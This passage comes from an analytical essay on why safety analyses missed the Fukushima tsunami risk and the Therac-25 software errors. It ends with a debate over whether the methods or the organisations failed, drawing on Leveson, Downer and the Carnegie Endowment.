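According to the IAEA, engineers elsewhere in the 1970s commonly compensated by assuming an earthquake larger than the largest on record, at the closest point to the site. They could also use evidence from similar places. Earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska had occurred in the 1960s on the same belt of plate boundaries around the Pacific as the Japan Trench, so the IAEA thinks Japanese engineers could have assumed a magnitude above 9 there. TEPCO had based the tsunami height in the licence on the Chilean earthquake, but it treated that earthquake only as a distant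 source and did not consider what one of that size would do close to Japan.

The IAEA made its argument in hindsight, but the idea that earthquakes vary along a trench was not new. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to a widely cited paper by the seismologist Masataka Ando. He had studied another Japanese trench and argued that large earthquakes on a plate boundary do not simply repeat, so the last one may not be the largest possible.

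### The evidence for a larger tsunami

In July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method, a government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded in a long-term assessment that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Honshu to the latitude of Tokyo, including the stretch off Fukushima. The assessment did not include a source model. According to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, the civil engineers considered this possibility in their work on a probabilistic method, which they began in 2003. In 2007 another government body, the Central Disaster Management Council, decided not to plan for such an earthquake because it was unclear whether anyone could assume a source where no earthquake had occurred.

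Researchers were also learning more about the Jogan tsunami, which flooded the plain around Sendai in 869. Historians had long known of it, and a 1974 Soviet catalogue listed it among the strongest in the region, but its height at Fukushima was much less certain. A 2001 study of sand deposits put it at only 2 to 4 metres there, too low to cause concern at the plant. By 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues had proposed a fault that extended south to the sea off Fukushima, though they thought more surveys were needed to determine its position.

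In 2006 TEPCO tried out the civil engineers' unfinished probabilistic method and estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi once in 100,000 to a million years. TEPCO presented the study at a conference and said it was a test of the method, not a forecast. The study is weaker evidence against TEPCO than it may appear, because although it shows that the company's engineers could conceive of a tsunami above the level of the reactor buildings, anyone who took the numbers at face value would have felt reassured. If the higher frequency were correct, the chance of such a tsunami within the next five years would have been only about 1 in 20,000, though one did come within that time.

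In a more alarming trial calculation in 2008, TEPCO simulated the earthquake behind the 1896 Meiji Sanriku tsunami as if its fault lay along the trench off Fukushima. The 1896 tsunami had reached 38 metres on a coast to the north and killed 22,000 people. The simulated tsunami reached 9.3 metres at the pumps of Units 1 to 4, 10.2 metres in front of Units 5 and 6, and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres. The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, attributes this calculation to a repeat of the 869 earthquake, but the IAEA, which later questioned TEPCO about it, identifies the source as the 1896 earthquake.

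TEPCO ran a separate trial calculation using Satake's fault model for the Jogan tsunami. It gave a height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, which would not have flooded the ground around the reactors. Even this milder result should have worried the company, because it was more than two metres above any level the pumps were protected against, and most of the emergency generators needed those pumps for cooling.

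In June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, publicly asked a nuclear safety panel why the Jogan tsunami was missing from the material before it. "I find it unacceptable," he said, according to Kageyama's (2012) Associated Press article, *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*. Between November 2009 and March 2010, TEPCO searched the coast for sand left by old tsunamis. It found some at two sites north of the plant but none at three sites to the south. A lack of sand is poor evidence that no wave came, because the coast at the plant had been a high cliff, as one seismologist remarked.

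TEPCO took the results to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Its briefing paper mentioned waves of up to about 10 metres and promised a new assessment of the plant by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who led NISA's earthquake-safety section, told Kageyama that he had not seen the estimates before and had asked for a speedy response. NISA ordered no immediate action. In February it had allowed Unit 1 to operate for another ten years after a review that focused on ageing equipment and did not reconsider the tsunami risk.

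### Was the 15.7 metres only hypothetical?

TEPCO's main defence is that the 2008 result came from an invented wave source. A spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that TEPCO had carried out the trial voluntarily, under severe assumptions and "without reasonable wave source models". The company had modelled an earthquake from one place as if it had happened in another, where nobody had recorded anything similar. TEPCO also points out that it followed the standard all Japanese utilities used and asked the civil engineers to review the wave sources.

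All of this is accurate, and a company can't redesign a plant after every exploratory calculation. But the 145 accepted simulations were hypothetical too, as any estimate of a future tsunami must be. None exactly reproduced a real earthquake, though they all stayed close to a past one in the same place. TEPCO required this before it would take a result seriously, which placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought the plant was in danger. The government's earthquake experts had said in 2002 that a large earthquake could occur off Fukushima, and nobody had shown that it could not.

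TEPCO also had options short of redesigning the plant, and the IAEA criticises it for taking no interim measures while the studies continued. TEPCO set up an internal group to examine countermeasures in August 2010, two years after the trial calculation. In November 2010 it told an international symposium that it had confirmed the plant's safety using the 2002 method, which gave a maximum water level of 5.7 metres.

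### Why a higher wave was so destructive

The earthquake exceeded the plant's design figures but did little harm to the safety equipment. At Units 2, 3 and 5, horizontal shaking in one direction was 15 to 26% stronger than the levels in TEPCO's latest reassessment, but the buildings had large reserves of strength because Japanese practice is to run several design calculations and use the most conservative. With flooding, by contrast, a slightly higher water level can make a generator that was working normally fail completely, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect.

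The earthquake cut all six power lines from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started, as designed, and kept the cooling systems running until the tsunami arrived about 45 minutes later. Water then destroyed the seawater pumps and covered the ground around the reactor buildings to a depth of more than five metres in places. Twelve of the 13 diesel generators stopped working. Most were in basements. The flood also reached the batteries of Units 1 and 2 and the switchboards that workers could have used to connect outside power.

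These supplies were supposed to back each other up, but flooding across the whole site is a common-cause failure, in which one event can disable them all. Extra generators in the same basements would have flooded too. Neighbouring reactors did not help either. The IAEA notes that most safety assessments count equipment shared between reactors as extra protection because they assume that only one reactor has an accident.

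Without cooling, the fuel in the three operating reactors melted over the next few days. When Units 1 and 2 lost power, their operators also lost their instruments and had to collect car batteries to get readings. The fuel in Units 5 and 6 did not melt because one generator survived and workers connected both reactors to it.

### The plants that came through

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the closest nuclear plant to the earthquake. The tsunami there was about as high as at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa's reactors shut down safely. In the late 1960s, its engineers interviewed local people, considered the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, and initially estimated a tsunami height of about 3 metres, almost as low as TEPCO's estimate. But they also took account of the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose heights at the site they did not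 know, and placed the plant at an elevation of 14.8 metres.

That decision saved the plant by a small margin. The earthquake lowered the ground by a metre, to 13.8 metres, and published figures for the tsunami's height range from 13 to 13.8 metres. Some water reached a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit, and the earthquake cut four of the five power lines.

Tohoku Electric applied the 2002 method at Onagawa and got 13.6 metres, close to the height of the 2011 tsunami there. TEPCO applied the same method at Fukushima Daiichi and got less than half the actual height. The simulations could give a good answer where the record contained large earthquakes nearby, but the record near Fukushima contained none, and refining the simulations could not make up for that.

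The comparison with Onagawa is a little unfair to TEPCO's original engineers. Onagawa lies among V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, on a coast with a long history of disasters, while the coast at Fukushima is straight and had records of tsunamis only a few metres high. Tohoku Electric's engineers therefore had more reason to fear a large tsunami. Still, they chose 14.8 metres, more than their calculation required, to leave a wide margin for what they did not know.

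Tokai Daini, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, survived because of a much smaller precaution. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published a tsunami scenario for its own disaster planning, which led the plant's owner to raise the wall around the seawater pumps. The owner finished a new side wall on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. One pump pit flooded because workers had not yet sealed the gaps around its pipes, and the plant lost one of its three generators, but the other two kept working. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the plant would almost certainly have lost all three without these changes.

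### Could TEPCO have prevented the accident?

Acton and Hibbs argue that the accident could have been prevented. They say that TEPCO and NISA might have predicted a tsunami of this size if they had followed international practice, and that the plant would have withstood it if TEPCO had upgraded the plant to the best standards of the time. The second claim does not depend on an accurate forecast. European operators had strengthened their plants after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, and TEPCO could have done the same by moving emergency power uphill, putting it in watertight rooms and protecting the pumps.

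Synolakis and Kânoğlu go further and regard TEPCO's tsunami work as incompetent. They criticise its 2010 simulation for using a grid too coarse to represent the breakwater and for leaving out how far the water would run up over the site. They estimate that raising the generators by six metres would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that the generators would probably have survived. Their focus on the generators is too narrow, because with the pumps and switchboards under water, the plant would have had difficulty using the power or getting rid of the heat. Raising a few generators would have gained valuable time, but a reliable defence also needed the other measures.

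Seismologists did not expect the earthquake that occurred. In January 2011 the government's earthquake researchers repeated a forecast of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi, the region where the 2011 earthquake began, and gave it a 99% probability within 30 years. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9, released well over 100 times as much energy as the forecast one would have, and broke several sections of the trench that experts had thought would move separately. According to the IAEA, waves from different sections reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other, but did not do so at the Fukushima Daini plant, 12 kilometres south, where the tsunami reached only about 9 metres. Synolakis and Kânoğlu doubt this kind of explanation and think the shape of the seabed or the land more likely caused the difference.

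The near match between 15.7 metres in the trial and 15.5 metres in reality is partly luck. The trial used a much smaller earthquake, and it predicted that the water in front of Units 1 to 4 would stay below the 10-metre ground and that the site would flood from the ends. In 2011 the sea came over the front. A wall built to fit the trial might have been highest in the wrong place. Watertight rooms and power supplies on higher ground would have helped whichever way the water came.

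The civil engineers have since accepted much of the criticism. In the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016*, they explain that the technology was still developing in 2002, so they used the largest recorded tsunami as a benchmark and expected users to add new knowledge as it appeared. They concede that the record was insufficient and that larger tsunamis had happened without their knowing. They consider it at least as great a failing that nobody had prepared adequately for a tsunami above the design height. The second admission is more important because it applies even if no one could have predicted the earthquake.

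Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to TEPCO's managers. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of professional negligence. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned a ruling that had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages. The judges did not think the evidence before the accident was strong enough to hold the executives responsible for failing to foresee such a tsunami. These rulings help guard against hindsight because the judges examined what particular people knew and when. But they concern personal liability, and a hazard estimate can be unsound even if no manager is guilty of a crime. Even when a danger is too unclear to legally oblige anyone to act, a safety analyst has to judge whether the plant is safe enough given that uncertainty, and the evidence from 2008 was enough to put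 the plant's safety in doubt.

### Practice since the accident

Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose rules require operators to define a standard tsunami for each plant and to refer to the probability of a larger one. Operators must now upgrade existing plants when knowledge improves and prepare for events beyond the design basis. Under these rules, TEPCO could not have left the tsunami height in the plant's licence at 3.122 metres for 45 years.

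The rules still depend on what operators submit. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, had a good reputation. It had voluntarily strengthened the plant against earthquakes before 2006, and within weeks of the Fukushima accident it began work on an 18-metre seawall. Then, in January 2026, it disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly when calculating the ground shaking that two of Hamaoka's reactors must withstand, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority halted its review of their restart. Because the case concerns possible misconduct rather than honest misjudgment, it is weak evidence of how well careful analysts estimate rare hazards. But it shows that an operator can still influence the hazard estimate through its choice of earthquake data, before a regulator sees any result.

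## Why did the Therac-25's safety analysis miss its software errors?

AECL's engineers missed the software errors because their 1983 safety analysis covered faults in the computer's hardware but excluded mistakes in the program. The machine relied mainly on that program to keep patients safe. Excluding a whole class of causes was a broader omission than the one in TEPCO's simulations, which left out one stretch of an ocean trench. When clinics began to report burned patients in 1985, AECL looked for the cause in the hardware.

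### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. It treated shallow tumours with electrons at energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts. It treated deeper tumours with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target at 25 million electron volts.

A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. Electron mode used scanning magnets to spread the narrow beam over the treatment area. X-ray mode used the target and a cone-shaped flattener that evened out the X-rays. A third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off in this position.

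The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode. With the target and flattener in place, the patient received an ordinary dose. If the machine produced that current with the turntable in either of the other positions, a concentrated electron beam reached the patient. A typical treatment dose was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and several of the overdoses exceeded 15,000 rads.

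AECL and a French company, CGR, had built an earlier two-mode machine, the Therac-20, by adding a computer to an accelerator that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept mechanical interlocks, which stop a machine from operating when something is out of place, and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware. The computer now moved the turntable and checked its position, so one programming error could both create the hazard and defeat the safeguard against it. According to Leveson and Turner, a single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from the code of the even older Therac-6.

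### The fault tree of March 1983

The computer-controlled Therac-25 had been on the market for a few months when AECL drew up its fault tree. The analysis rested on three assumptions:

1. Extensive testing, on a simulator and on machines in the field, had reduced programming errors. The analysis did not include any that remained.
2. A program does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying.
3. Computer errors come from faulty hardware or from random disturbances, such as alpha particles and electromagnetic noise.

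The second assumption is true, and the third is a reasonable list of ways a correct program can fail. But together, the three assumptions excluded from the fault tree any failure caused by a computer correctly executing a faulty program.

The fault tree did include computer errors. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, and justified neither. Two wrong-mode events then occurred within three weeks at a single clinic. Leveson and Turner give no unit for AECL's figures. If they are rates per hour, the chance of even one wrong-mode event would have been about 1 in 600, even if eleven machines had run day and night from the start of 1983 to January 1987, a total of fewer than 400,000 hours.

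The fault tree's probability for "Computer selects wrong mode" may have been right for hardware faults, and AECL could argue that it covered only those. But the label appears to include every cause, so a reader would have concluded that the danger was negligible.

### Why a design error has no failure rate

Failure rates suit parts such as valves, which wear out with use. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day and never gets worse. The program does the same thing every time it receives the same inputs at the same moments, so how often the mistake causes a failure depends on how often people create the conditions that trigger it.

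How often a software error causes failures can depend on who is using the machine. A school used a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago to train radiation therapists, and whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The trouble would then disappear for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that certain unusual ways of editing the treatment data set off a programming error. Only beginners edited the data in those ways, so an engineer who measured the failure rate in a quiet month would have got zero, even though the code was the same all year.

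Software can have a failure rate for a particular pattern of use, and testers can estimate it by reproducing that pattern. The estimate stops being valid when operators change their habits or the manufacturer moves the code to a different machine. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson (2017) raised a more practical objection in her retrospective *The Therac-25*, arguing that anyone who knew enough about a particular flaw to calculate how often it would cause harm would also know enough to fix it. Analysts therefore have to plan for undiscovered flaws without knowing how often they will cause harm.

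### The data-entry error at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man with electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most of her patients had X-ray treatment. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed return quickly to move through the remaining fields.

The program ran several tasks at once, which passed information to each other through shared variables. AECL later described the fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from that description:

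1. One task read the first entry, looked up the beam settings for X-ray mode and began setting the magnets that bend the beam. This took about eight seconds.
2. When the cursor reached the bottom of the screen, another task recorded that data entry was complete.
3. The program was supposed to notice any edits while it set the magnets. But it looked for them only while a certain flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first of several delays.
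4. The operator changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The task that controlled the turntable used the new entry and moved it to the electron position. The task that had chosen the beam settings never registered the change.
5. Data entry still counted as complete, so the program went ahead. Nothing in it compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

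The software error was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of two simultaneous activities finished first. The screen showed an electron treatment with the beam ready, but the machine was set to produce the much stronger current used for X-rays.

When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, because radiation this intense saturated the detectors and made them read low. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the beam hit the patient again as he tried to get up. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. Later simulations indicated that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed, and he died five months after the accident.

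### The counter at Yakima

The second known error injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator turned the table to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to return it for treatment.

While the machine waited for such commands, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. Another task checked the turntable's position only if that variable was not zero. But the variable was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass.

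The operator gave the command at such a moment. The machine turned on the full 25-million-volt beam with the mirror in its path and neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. The patient's doctors had prescribed 86 rads, but he received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose. AECL corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

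These mistakes are obscure, and a hazard analyst could not reasonably be expected to find them in a fault tree. But AECL's analysts could have identified the danger without finding them, by supposing that the program had the turntable in the wrong position, for whatever reason, and asking what else would stop the beam. They would have found that very little would. Leveson and Turner recommend this approach, in which the analyst treats the software as one component that can fail and makes sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

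### Why years of use had not revealed the errors

Clinics began using the Therac-25 in 1983, and the clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with it before its first accident. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her textbook on system safety, notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. She thinks AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

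The Tyler error appeared only when someone typed fast, so it became more likely as operators gained experience. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, who had needed practice to do it himself, told him to enter the data quickly. After operators complained before the first delivery that typing in a treatment took too long, AECL had also made fast entry easier by letting them copy existing values with the return key.

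AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL did a little of its testing on a simulator and most of it on the complete machine. Edward Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, thought testing was unlikely to catch errors that depended on an operator acting within a very short interval.

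Operators saw far too many warnings. One therapist reported 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The machine identified many faults only by a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a pause, the operator could press "P" to continue up to five times before having to reset the machine. The Tyler operator had been told in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

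The Therac-20 should have provided the best warning, because it contained the same data-entry error. Its hardware kept the beam off, so the only symptom in Chicago was a blown fuse. The older machine's good safety record was partly due to its hardware interlocks, but AECL reused some of its code in the Therac-25 without them. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 used any Therac-20 routines.

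### Six overdoses on eleven machines

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's initial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or possibly twice | Told the physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Suspected a faulty microswitch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much less than in 1987 | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury |
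| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical fault |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Reproduced the error with Hager's instructions |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Checked the hardware for a week, then found the counter error |

After the first accident, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. The company did not investigate, and its quality assurance manager later called the physicist's enquiries "rather odd questions".

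AECL had a better opportunity to find the software errors after the Hamilton accident, because it accepted that the machine had injured someone. The Therac-25 had repeatedly stopped and reported "no dose", and the operator had pressed "P" after each of the first four stops. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers found that one broken connection could make the reported position ambiguous, and they corrected this weakness. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident.

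Leveson and Turner suspect that AECL got this number by multiplying the failure probability of a microswitch, typically 10⁻⁵, by those of the other interlocks. If so, the calculation again left out the software, and the improvement it showed applied only to a fault that may have been unrelated to the accident. They think a software error was a more likely cause, because the machine's behaviour and the patient's injuries resembled those in a later accident at Yakima. Miller suspected the counter error.

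Others asked for a more general safeguard. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a sensor, independent of the computer, to confirm the turntable's position. In November Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau also asked AECL for an independent interlock, and for dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment so that operators could not continue just by pressing "P". AECL cut the number of retries from five to three and did not install the interlock. The consultant and the bureau had recognised that patients needed protection if the computer was wrong, even though they had not found an error in the code.

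A simple calculation shows how strongly one accepted overdose should have counted against the 1983 analysis. Suppose that AECL had been 99% sure the analysis was complete, in which case the chance of an overdose by mid-1985 was one in a million. Suppose it allowed a 1% chance that the analysis had missed something important, which would make the chance one in ten. After an overdose, the two explanations compare as

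0.99 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶ against 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³,

which is odds of 1,000 to 1 that something was missing. The inputs are invented, but much more favourable ones would still leave the analysis in serious doubt. AECL did conclude that it had missed something, but it settled on a switch and then claimed more confidence in the machine than before.

That confidence affected the next case. When a patient in Yakima developed striped burns in December 1985, the hospital wrote to AECL, which replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible and said there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the new safety devices and the claimed 100,000-fold improvement. The staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and recorded the cause as unknown.

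AECL told Hager much the same after the first Tyler accident. The clinic had an engineering firm look for an electrical fault. The firm found none, and the clinic resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks afterwards. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

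Some of AECL's early disbelief is understandable. The law did not require hospitals to report accidents, the faults were hard to reproduce, and doctors in Marietta and Yakima had first looked for medical explanations. But by March 1986 AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, had corresponded with the Yakima hospital, and had heard of the Marietta patient through a lawsuit, so it is hard to see how it could still tell Hager that it knew of no overexposures.

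The Therac-25 remained dangerous after the Tyler error was found. AECL's first remedy was to have clinics remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the hazard, and the two spent months negotiating a fuller plan. The counter error caused the sixth overdose before AECL had installed the resulting changes, which its quality assurance manager said would have prevented the overdose. In February 1987, the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell clinics to stop routine use. The final plan included a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and an independent turntable sensor like the one the Hamilton consultant had recommended in 1985.

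### AECL's second analysis

AECL's analysis after the accidents did include software, assigning it the generic failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour that Leveson and Turner criticise. This was at least cautious, because such a rate would be unacceptable if the software alone could cause an overdose, whereas the 1983 figures had made the same danger look negligible.

AECL did other parts of the work better. In its FMEA, it counted any combination of software faults as a single event, so it gave the program no credit for catching its own mistakes. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code behind four dangerous functions. The consultant found no faulty path in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, but could not be confident in it because it was so complex and time was short, so AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. AECL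 reported that the other code was "straight-forward" and could not go wrong. Leveson and Turner doubt this, given how many tasks the program ran at once.

### How much can the case show?

Nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and had little information about how AECL developed and managed its software. AECL employees who testified in one lawsuit could not describe the programmer's training. Nobody can say which errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses, and AECL's account of the Tyler error leaves some questions unanswered.

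The case is also weak evidence about mature practice. Software safety analysis was so new that Leveson and Turner still found few published examples in 1993. One was a 1989 study of a nuclear plant's shutdown software, which a different division of AECL had written. A modern team would be much less likely to leave software out of its hazard analysis. But AECL also departed from practices that were well established in 1983. Hardware interlocks were standard on this kind of accelerator, and engineers already avoided designs in which one failed part could kill someone.

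The FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) addressed the omission by asking manufacturers to list software hazards as well as hardware hazards. It also asked them to grade a device by the harm it could do before counting any safeguards, and named radiation treatment systems as an example of the highest grade. Software faults still reached patients' devices after the Therac-25. The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to them.

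Leveson sees less progress in engineers' habits. She reports that manufacturers still replace hardware safeguards with software, and that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how often such assessments are wrong. She also invented STPA, a method that does not use probabilities. She says that nearly all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, which makes the Therac-25's coding errors unusual. MCAS fits her description better because its software did what Boeing had specified.

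As an alternative, she points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes predicted probabilities. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. By 2017, it had lost none of the submarines in the programme. The record is impressive, but the programme changed more than the use of probabilities, so the record cannot show how much that rule contributed.

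Specialists still disagree about what probability of failure to assign to software. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, stated that there was no agreed way to determine this probability and required manufacturers to assume 100%. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the 2015 edition dropped this rule. The institute had considered the rule highly problematic and believes manufacturers can make realistic estimates, but Leveson denies that they can.

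## Did the method fail, or did organisations fail to apply it?

The disagreement over software probabilities is part of a larger one about what the three cases show. Many investigators blame organisations, saying good practice existed but people ignored it or applied it loosely because of cost, schedule and weak regulators. Leveson blames the standard methods, in which analysts look for broken parts and assume that people will respond correctly. Two sociologists, Charles Perrow and John Downer, argue that some accidents cannot be anticipated by any analysis.

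The answer affects how far anyone should trust a safety engineer. If organisations were at fault, a careful engineer who was free to apply the methods properly would have got these cases right. If the methods were at fault, the same engineer would have applied them correctly and still got the cases wrong. If nobody could have foreseen the accidents, better engineers or methods would not have helped.

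### Good practice that organisations ignored

Acton and Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, make this case most fully for Fukushima. The IAEA called for computer modelling of tsunamis in 1983, yet Japan's basic guide to reactor safety design, last updated in 1990, did not mention tsunamis by name. They trace the neglect to a regulator that was not independent of the industry, a preoccupation with earthquakes, nuclear officials who would not take advice from other fields, and a widespread belief that a severe accident was impossible. Perrow (2012) reports in *Getting to Catastrophe* that TEPCO reversed its position in November 2012 and admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings.

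The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blame the 737 MAX crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, secretive managers and an FAA too close to the company it regulated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification omitted some of the rules and methods then available for examining how systems interact and how people cope with them, and applied others only in part. AECL also fits the explanation that organisations failed to apply the method, since it left out hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines.

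Boeing largely followed the rules. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX complied with FAA regulations, and the House committee's staff conclude that a system which passes such an aircraft is itself flawed. The panel reached a similar view of the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer certify parts of a modified aircraft under older requirements, some dating from 1967 in this case. It found that the process had been followed and had worked for separate changes, but did not deal adequately with their combined effect or with human factors, so following the rule more strictly would not have exposed the flaws in MCAS.

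"Best practice" is also easier to identify afterwards. European operators strengthened their plants because the 1999 flood at Blayais in France surprised them. The Carnegie Endowment lists other events that exceeded a plant's design basis: the 2004 tsunami at Madras in India, a 2007 earthquake at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan, and a 2011 earthquake at North Anna in Virginia. The safety margins held each time, but analysts in four countries had set the design basis too low, and the failings of Japanese institutions cannot explain the errors in France, India and the United States.

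Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, objects that blaming organisations can protect a risk assessment from almost any evidence. Assessments come with conditions, such as proper maintenance and correct handling, so after an accident their authors can point to a broken rule and keep the calculation. He calls this the "compliance defense" and describes three others that people used after Fukushima:

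- The assessment did not fail, because the tsunami exceeded the design basis. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant could even be considered a "success" given the scale of the disaster.
- The failure is irrelevant elsewhere, because the reactors were old or the regulator was Japanese.
- The assessment was wrong, but experts have since corrected it.

Downer accepts that all of these are partly true. His objection is strongest when someone relies on the assessment to decide whether to build a plant. That person needs to know the risk of the plant as a real company will run it, shortcuts included, and a figure that assumes everyone obeys the rules will be too low.

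The accident record cannot settle the matter, because both sides can explain it. Acton and Hibbs count two major releases of radiation from civilian nuclear plants, or one per 7,500 years of reactor operation, which implies about 15,000 years in total. An IAEA advisory group believed that best practice would make such releases about 15 times rarer, or one per 112,500 years. At that rate, the expected number in 15,000 years is 0.13, and the chance of two or more is a little under 1%. Acton and Hibbs would attribute the gap to poor practice, while Downer would say that the calculations behind such targets cannot be trusted.

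### Standard methods that look for the wrong thing

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that engineers in general mistake reliability for safety, as she had charged AECL with doing. Traditional methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, so the analyst looks for things that might fail. Her own theory treats accidents as failures of control. A pilot, a computer or a regulator acts on a model of what it controls, and if that model is wrong, an accident can happen even when every part is working.

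The MAX fits this theory well. MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading, the pilots did not know that MCAS existed, Boeing misjudged how they would respond, and some FAA specialists may not have known how powerful MCAS had become. The guidance also allowed Boeing to assume that the crew would respond correctly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that designers remove hazards through design and rely on pilots as little as possible.

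But a part did fail on the MAX, and an FMEA, which the "major" rating made unnecessary, might have shown how much depended on that part. The weakness was therefore the rule that based the amount of analysis on an early opinion about severity. Leveson's criticism applies more to that rule than to FMEA.

AECL's assumptions about computer errors are close to a caricature of the thinking Leveson criticises. But a fault tree can include software errors, and AECL's analysts chose to leave them out.

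Her theory helps least with Fukushima, where the hardest problem was estimating the size of a natural event. The Carnegie Endowment found a flaw in the civil engineers' method, which assessed only the water level and ignored the water's force and the debris it carries. TEPCO also seems to have applied the method incompletely, since IAEA inspectors found that its calculations did not reflect the plant's detailed layout. But correcting both the method and its use would not have added the missing earthquake to the list.

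Leveson counts managers and regulators among the controllers, which lets her theory cover organisational failures as well. This breadth makes it useful for investigating accidents but hard to refute, because almost any accident can be called a failure of control. Only trials on systems whose hazards are already known can show whether analysts find more hazards with her methods than with the older ones.

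### Accidents beyond any analysis

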